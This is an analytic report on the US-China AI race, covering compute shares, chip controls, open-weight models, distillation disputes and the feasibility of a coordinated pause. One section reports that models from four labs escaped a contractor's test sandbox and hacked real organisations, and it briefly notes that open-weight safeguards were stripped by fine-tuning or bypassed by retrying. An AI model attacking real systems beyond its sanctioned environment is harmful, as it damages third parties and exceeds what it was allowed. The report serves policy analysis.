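The AI Index counts "notable" models, roughly those that advanced the state of the art or had wide influence. In 2023 the United States released 61 and China 15, and in 2024 the figures were 40 and 15, according to Fudan University. In 2025 the United States released 50 and China 30, or 31 in Data Party THU's summary. That summary also lists five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom, all formal allies of the United States. If China released 30, the six countries released 88 in total, of which 57% were American, 34% Chinese and 9% from the four allies.

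This method gives a small model the same weight as a huge one. Poleg instead added up the estimated computing power used to train the notable models in Epoch AI's database. By that measure, the United States and China account for nearly all of the total, and the allies for almost none.

The United States has a larger share of the world's computing power than of its models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the performance of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. China's share had apparently doubled from 20% to 40% between 2019 and early 2022 before falling, but Pilz and colleagues had so little data for those years that they were unsure whether the rise was real. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that uses Epoch AI's data, puts the European Union below 5% and all remaining countries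 combined at about 5%. Germany, Japan and France were once leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that they now play marginal roles in AI.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer estimates, which use customs records to track chips. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

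An AI chip may be in a different country from its owner or user. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies own about 11%, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which takes the figure from the same data. They also rent capacity abroad.

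The best American and Chinese models are almost level in performance rankings. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, and that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% in March 2026. A percentage gap in scores does not translate directly into months of lead or a difference in usefulness. China's developers got this close with much less hardware and money. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

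| Measure | United States | Allied countries | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2025 | 50 | At least 8 | 30 or 31 |
| AI supercomputer performance by location, March 2025 | About 75% | Part of the remaining 10% | About 15% |
| AI computing power by destination since 2022 | 72% | Part of the remaining 18% | About 10% |
| Best model, March 2026 | First | Not in contention, apart from DeepMind's part in Google's models | 2.7% behind |

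An agreement among the United States and its allies would therefore cover about two-thirds of notable models and at least three-quarters of the computing power, but it would leave out developers whose best models are nearly as good as America's. In the 2013 model of an AI race, the leading team has less room for caution when the second team is close, so the ranking of AI models by performance is the most worrying of the three measures. The distribution of computing power is more encouraging, because a few companies under one government's law control most of the computing power needed for the next generation of models.

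### Shared owners, suppliers and staff

Several developers have a financial interest in their rivals. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic while building their own models, and Microsoft has invested in Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot and Zhipu. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral.

Bostrom recommended that developers own shares in one another, and the 2013 model can be used to estimate how much this might help. Suppose a company cares only about profit and would get nothing if its rival won, so its enmity is 1. A 10% stake in the rival would reduce that to 0.9. If the rival led by 0.2, it could then raise its safety from 0.2 to about 0.22. This effect is small, and the investment also funds the rival's next AI model, so it may speed up the race.

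Developers also rely on the same suppliers. MUFG estimates that Nvidia has over 80% of the market for AI accelerators, the chips that train and run large models. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of the advanced ones using machines from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. US allies now matter more as suppliers of equipment than as developers of frontier models. Taiwan is essential to the supply chain but has had no formal alliance with the United States since 1980.

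OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from larger technology companies, some of which compete with them. A provider can see roughly how much hardware a developer uses and could in principle cut it off, which would be useful for enforcing an agreement. But the provider earns more when the developer uses more. Epoch AI reports that the two companies have been adding computing power faster than the world as a whole. If that continues, the supply of new chips will start to limit their growth, and they will have to compete more directly for the same hardware.

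Staff moves can also create new competitors. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Mistral's came from DeepMind and Meta. People who have worked together may still disagree about safety, which is partly why Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% fall in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Arrivals a year earlier were therefore still about 55% of the 2017 level, so about half of the total fall came in the last year. The United States still has more AI researchers than any other country. But if fewer foreigners come to work there, American and Chinese developers will have fewer colleagues in common.

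Joint AI research between the United States and China grew quickly and then levelled off. The 2023 edition of the AI Index reported that the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but rose by only 2.1% in the final year, the slowest growth of the period. WIRED later found that such papers made up about 3% of those at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, in both 2024 and 2025. These papers keep academics in contact, but they are weaker evidence of links between frontier developers, which publish less of their most valuable work.

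### Chip controls and China's response

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, aiming to slow China's development of AI with military uses. Chinese developers depended heavily on American hardware. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) cites an analyst's estimate that about 60% of China's leading models relied on Nvidia.

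President Trump partly reversed the policy in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The H200 was about 18 months behind Nvidia's best, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The Commerce Department then replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff, independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the quantity sold to American customers.

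This time China held back the trade. In January 2026 Chinese officials restricted H200 purchases to special cases such as university research, because they wanted companies to use domestic chips. The United States later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) reported that the companies pulled back after guidance from Beijing, which was also worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

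Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this route with a rule that requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* reports that existing centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get approval, and that some shopping and social media recommendation systems are exempt. The rule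 also adds licence requirements for chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. Thailand is a formal American ally, so the US government does not treat an alliance as enough protection against diversion.

Congress may go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which was not yet law:

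- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict the chip-making tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments, then impose the controls on foreign companies if necessary.

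The Match Act could make cooperation among allies harder, since the Dutch and Japanese governments would be negotiating under threat. Congress wants chips tracked to prevent smuggling, but tracking might also make cooperation easier, because an international agreement on computing power would need a way to locate chips.

China has responded to US chip controls mainly by restricting mineral exports. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a material used in semiconductors. China added controls on rare earths in 2025. After Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce that October, China suspended the 2024 ban for a year.

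The truce rested partly on an unwritten bargain in which the United States refrained from new technology restrictions and China kept exporting the minerals. The November rule strained that bargain. China's commerce ministry threatened counter-measures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later it extended the suspension of the minerals ban, but only for two months. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser pointed out that China had kept its general licensing rules and its ban on exports for American military use.

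| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US block on Nvidia's most advanced chips for China | In force |
| US licences for the H200 | Available case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Issued on 16 November, with 90 days for existing data centres |
| Three further US chip bills | Attached to the defence package, not yet law |
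| Chinese limits on H200 imports | About 600,000 chips reported waiting in Hong Kong |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Additional Chinese rare earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027, when the trade truce also expires |

In the race models, chip controls may widen the American lead and give American developers more time for safety work, but they also raise enmity by giving China a reason to see an American success as a threat. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that chips did not appear in China's official account of the two presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, although they had been among the most closely watched issues beforehand.

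Opponents of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chips and so destroy American leverage. Trump made a similar point after the summit. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reported that he wanted to sell China only older chips but warned that China would otherwise make its own. China will struggle to do so in the short term. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. So the controls probably limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use, but they have not kept Chinese models far behind.

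### How a shared contractor spread one failure

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all used the same contractor, the Israeli company Irregular, to test how well their models could attack computer systems. The tests were supposed to run in a simulation cut off from the internet. Because of a set-up mistake, models from all four companies could reach the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

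Irregular told the developers in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July, followed by OpenAI on 4 August and Meta on 5 August. Meta said its model had exploited a weakness in another company's online service (Hamit, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*). Google confirmed only in September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reported that Google had notified the companies but had not thought a public announcement necessary, because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm.

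Irregular confirmed that the failures at four AI companies, which for weeks had seemed to the public to be separate, all had the same cause. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concluded that this was mainly a problem with one supplier rather than evidence that four developers had lost control of their models. The supplier problem explains how the models got online, but it is still a concern that models from all four companies attacked real targets once they could, even though their instructions described the exercise as a simulation.

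Sharing a tester makes failures happen together, though it does not necessarily cause more of them. Suppose that any tester has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a year. If four developers each use a different tester, the chance that at least one developer is affected is about 19%, but the chance that all four are is less than one in 100,000. If they share a tester, both chances are 5%. The average number of developers affected is the same either way. Simultaneous failures are worse if the developers are supposed to check one another, or if a government relies on the same tester to tell it which models are safe.

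Sharing a contractor also had an advantage, because the contractor could recognise the common cause and warn every client at once. Irregular said it would publish a paper on safer testing, which could help developers that had never hired it. But the four companies decided separately when to tell the public, and Google did so about seven weeks after Anthropic.

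## Open-weight models since 2023 and their effect on the race

In February 2023 Meta offered Llama, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan, and Meta lost control over who used them. In March, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest Llama on 52,000 examples they had generated with one of OpenAI's closed models. Their model, Alpaca, cost less than $600 to make and behaved much like OpenAI's on simple requests. In July Meta let anyone download Llama 2, and its licence allowed all but the largest companies to use it commercially.

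### What a release does to an agreement

The leading developers might agree to withhold models that are good at breaking into computer networks until defenders have repaired the most exposed software. But the agreement would come too late if one of them had already published the weights of such a model, because it would not bind the people who have copies.

An open-weight model's safeguards offer little protection either. Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). Some later models needed even less effort. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

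Open-weight releases weaken an agreement to limit which models people may use more than they weaken an agreement to pause development. Someone who downloads a model can run it and fine-tune it, but still needs a great deal of data and computing power to train a more capable successor.

Open-weight models also make one part of cooperation easier, because a government can examine a rival country's model without asking permission. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026. It found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, but seemed harder to hijack than other Chinese open models. CAISI and its British counterpart then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model's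 safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

China's own institutes cannot examine the weights of Claude or GPT in this way. Inspecting a published model also does not reveal what its developer is training now, which another government would need to know before agreeing to a pause.

### The dispute over marginal risk

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. The usual defence of open-source software is that more people can find its flaws, which the maintainers can then repair. Seger and colleagues thought this worked less well for AI, because researchers often don't know how to remove a harmful ability and a malicious user has no reason to install the improved version. They recommended getting the benefits of openness in other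 ways, such as giving outside researchers special access to closed models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that most warnings of this kind lacked a comparison. They wanted researchers to estimate marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, web search and other existing tools. A chatbot's explanation of how to grow a virus, for example, adds little risk if a textbook contains it too. To estimate marginal risk, an analyst starts with a specific threat, works out how much of the harm happens already and how well existing defences limit it, then assesses what the open model adds and how easily defenders could adapt. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on several kinds of misuse and found that it rarely completed all these steps.

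The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president, used the same idea in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

Neither side wants to release everything or nothing, but they disagree about what to do before there is evidence of whether a model is dangerous. Released weights cannot be recalled, so proof of danger that arrives after release comes too late for that model. But a government that restricts models on suspicion gives up research and competition that might have done a lot of good.

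Open models were much weaker in 2023 and 2024 than they are now. The loss of safeguards and monitoring, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about, matters more when a model is close to the frontier. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, puts the cost at about $1,000 per attack. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. This shows that criminals use open models, but not how many of these attacks they could have carried out with other tools.

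Defenders also use open-weight models. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who thinks that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Another expert, Papadatos, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital, for example, can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

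If developers decide what to release by marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that of models already available, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. If each release may raise some risk by up to 5%, ten releases in a row can raise it by 63%. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss. It trained the model to be as harmful as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the result was weaker than its closed model o3 and at most slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. That was a good reason to think the release would do little harm, but OpenAI's standard depended partly on what Chinese companies had already published. Any agreement to withhold dangerous weights would therefore need to include those companies.

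### DeepSeek R1 and the change in American policy

For most of 2023 and 2024, open models were too far behind to put much pressure on the leaders. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with the largest version of Llama 3. DeepSeek moved faster. In January 2025 it released R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, only four months after OpenAI introduced its first model of this type. R1's licence let anyone use or change the model, or train other models on its outputs. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether developers would need so many chips.

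Sam Altman said soon afterwards that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which encouraged developers to release open models. It argued that these models had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models that August, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

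Meta, by contrast, moved away from open weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg had argued that closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal them, and would mainly deny them to small companies and universities. But in April 2026 Meta released its new leading model, Muse Spark, without its weights. It returned to open weights in August with another model, Muse Glimmer.

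By April 2026, Chinese companies had a clear lead in open models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released that month, scores 151.6, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8. The best closed model in Epoch AI's May 2026 data scores 159.4. Kimi K2.6 is therefore closer to the best closed model than to gpt-oss-120b, though gpt-oss-120b is eight months older.

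Chinese developers had commercial reasons to release open weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that doing so won them trust and users abroad but cost them some revenue. American support for open models was partly a response to that success. When both governments see open models as a way to gain influence, each has less reason to agree to limits on them, even if limits would make both safer.

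### Accusations of distillation

A closed model can help create an open one, as Alpaca had shown. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that by September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

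Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. The accusers are competitors with a stake in the answer, and outsiders can't see the logs. Some independent evidence suggests that distillation is common. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of American ones.

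The importance of the practice became clearer when the American companies made it harder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic stopped letting customers edit conversation histories, an ability that had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. One source told Reuters that such safeguards were part of the reason Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. The new American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

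The two causes are hard to separate. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that they affect different stages of training. Distillation mainly helps with post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks, so blocking it slows the smaller updates between flagships. The chip rule matters more for the initial training of a new flagship, which takes far more computing power.

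If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, they will slow down when those models stop improving, and a pause will set the leaders back less than the present gap suggests. Blocking distillation is a collective action problem, because a company that protects its own model gains little if a rival's model of similar quality remains easy to copy. GSMinfo reports that when OpenAI's and Anthropic's outputs became harder to obtain, Moonshot turned to models from Google and Meta.

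### New restrictions in late 2026

China may itself limit what its companies publish. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that need a licence for export or that nobody may export at all. A licence would be necessary for the weights and core technology of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
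- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a recognised measure.

As of 20 October, no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, had reached the second threshold. The third threshold is the vaguest, because there are many rankings and a model might enter the top ten on only one of them.

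The draft is less strict about open release than these thresholds suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) notes that technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, would be exempt. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) adds that the ministry has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. The public comment period ended on 15 November, but the rules were still a proposal in early December. Meanwhile, companies must register certain exports in advance, such as the sale or licensing of a listed technology abroad. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives them a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

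Some developers became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the ability of their latest models to carry out cyberattacks, and that Alibaba presented its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August. Removing material about attacks from the training data is a more durable safeguard than training a model to refuse, because a user would have to teach the model the missing skills. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, considers this a good compromise but says no existing method removes the risk completely.

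American policy has focused on who may use Chinese models. By mid-October the United States had not banned them or put their developers on its trade blacklist over distillation, though Zhou describes efforts to keep the models out of government purchasing. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models covers certain closed models and reportedly excludes open ones.

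China's proposal would treat capable models as strategic assets, much as China treats rare earths. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, fewer people would hold copies that no agreement can control. But CAISI and AISI would no longer be able to test those models, and American developers might be more alarmed by Chinese progress if they couldn't see it.

### How far behind are the open models?

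Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the two as level if the open model beat the leader in at least 5% of repeated calculations, each using a different random sample of the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

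Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter test. When Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, its score of 151.6 was above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the lag was about five months. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and Kimi K2.6's gap to the frontier grew from 6 points to almost 8. The lag in time barely changed, because Kimi K2.6 was still level with the frontier of the previous November.

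In July 2026, AISI reported that GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on longer attacks against simulated networks. On one with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

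AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models from most of 2025. The upper figure slightly understates V4-Pro's lag, because on the simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the leader at the time. AISI cautions that the result does not predict how soon open models will match the large improvements seen in April in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

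| Measurement | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
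| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't establish whether the lag is growing. They probably understate the lag. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, but warns that outside companies sometimes run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so a lag based on released models can miss part of its lead.

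### A six-month pause and a seven-week lead

In Bostrom's example, a developer has a working AI and needs another six months to build and test its controls. Open models will catch up two months before it finishes if they are four months behind, and at about the time it finishes if they are six or seven months behind. The developer may have somewhat longer, since it had its model before the public did, and competitors that relied on distillation would lose a source of progress. Open models therefore make a six-month pause risky for a leader, but perhaps not impossible.

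If the leading developer paused, its closed rivals would overtake it much sooner. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months. The top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives the median stay as about seven weeks. At that rate, three or four new models would take first place during a six-month pause. OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training in August 2026 lasted more than a quarter as long as the median stay.

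Tenure, however, measures how long a model stays first, while lag measures how long others take to reach its level. A company can stay first for a year with a rival only days behind it. It can also release a better model every seven weeks, giving each one a short tenure, while its nearest competitor is a year behind. In Epoch AI's data, for example, GPT-5.5 Pro took first place by surpassing models that included OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Pro.

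Some changes of leader are also too small to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro overtook GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 by 0.7 points, less than a tenth of the uncertainty in each score, yet this change has the same weight as any other in a count of leaders. Still, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all released models within a few points of one another between December 2025 and April 2026. This supports the conclusion that the closed leaders were much closer to each other than to the open models, although seven weeks is only a rough measure of the distance.

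In the 2013 race model, the rival that most limits a leader's caution is the one whose lag is smallest relative to its enmity. Suppose a closed rival is seven weeks behind the leader, an open developer is four months behind, and time behind is a fair measure of capability. The open developer would then limit the leader more only if its enmity were about two and a half times the closed rival's, or more than four times if it were seven months behind. An American company and a Chinese one could differ that much in enmity, but nobody has measured the difference.

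Closed rivals are the main obstacle to one company pausing alone. If the leading closed developers agreed to pause together, the length of the pause would depend on how far behind the open developers were. They are four to seven months behind, so a six-month pause would probably be close to the limit, and a longer one would need the open developers to agree too.

Even then, the problem would come mainly from capable developers outside the agreement. Zhipu would be just as close to the frontier if it kept GLM's weights secret. Publishing the weights lets many more people use a model of that quality, but few of them can train the next one. The lag is therefore a poor measure of how openness itself affects the race.

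### Did open releases make the leaders hurry?

The clearest evidence that an open release hurried a leading developer comes from Altman, who wrote a week after R1's release that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI released its model o3-mini four days later, but that was roughly on schedule, since Altman had said before R1 appeared that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks.

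Closed rivals have provoked at least as strong a reaction. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman soon declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 only 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, rather than the months it once gave them. Its sources blamed competition in general, and the rivals under discussion included both open and closed developers.

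None of this shows that an open release led a company to skip a particular safety test. Announcements about timing are also weak evidence, because companies like to seem energetic and a model may have been nearly ready anyway. It would be more informative to compare how long developers spent testing models released before a major open release with how long they spent on models released after it, but they rarely publish testing dates.

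The pressure may have increased since R1. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) claims that hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. In AISI's tests, on short tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A closed developer that can't compete on price has to offer something better, which gives it a reason to release its next model sooner.

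Open models can also create a deadline for safety work. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair software weaknesses before attackers have a comparable model without safeguards. Rushing to repair software is useful, unlike rushing to release a model, but it is harder if closed developers and defenders don't cooperate early.

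### Publishing weights without publishing methods

A developer can release a model without explaining how to make it. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, to teach R1 to reason. Other groups began reproducing the method on smaller models within days. In July 2025 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2, which it had trained itself with an architecture that closely followed that of DeepSeek's V3. Unlike most people who download a model, Moonshot had the staff and computing power to make use of DeepSeek's design.

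Publishing a method may affect the race more than publishing weights. Published weights give a model's abilities to everyone who can run it, including criminals, while a method mainly helps organisations that can afford to train a frontier model. Whether the leader can pause depends on how far behind these rivals are. Leading companies can also benefit from a rival's published methods. OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers and combine its ideas with more computing power.

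A broader measure of disclosure also shows the trend towards secrecy. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The researchers changed the companies and some of the questions, so part of the fall since 2024 may come from a harder test.

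Companies that publish weights do not consistently score higher on the index. Among them, IBM scored 95, but DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Those three scored below Google, at 41, and Anthropic, which scored 46 and publishes no weights. A low score does not prove that a company keeps its training recipe secret, because the index covers much more than technical methods. DeepSeek's papers, for example, describe its methods in unusual detail, but it lost points for omitting information about its data and the effects of its models.

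## Cooperation among American companies and allied governments, 2023 to 2026

Fitzgerald and colleagues expected AGI projects to coordinate more easily because most were based in the United States or allied countries. Between 2023 and 2026, the leading American companies made several joint safety promises, and allied governments set up institutes to test models together. The prediction held best where cooperation required little of companies.

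### Early agreements between companies

In July 2023 the Biden administration persuaded seven American companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI. Days later, four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research. A larger group of companies made further commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

| Arrangement | Who joined | What they agreed to do |
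|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, then nine more | Test models before release, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, then Amazon and Meta | Support safety research and, since 2025, exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities |
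| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first, including xAI, Mistral and Zhipu | Publish a safety framework by February 2025, and hold back any model whose severe risks they could not reduce enough |
| Mutual tests, summer 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Run their own safety tests on the other's public models and publish the results |

Companies kept the White House commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had good security that they did not disclose, but then their rivals could not tell that they had it.

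Members of the Frontier Model Forum have found their promises easier to keep because each company decides what to share and none has to delay a model.

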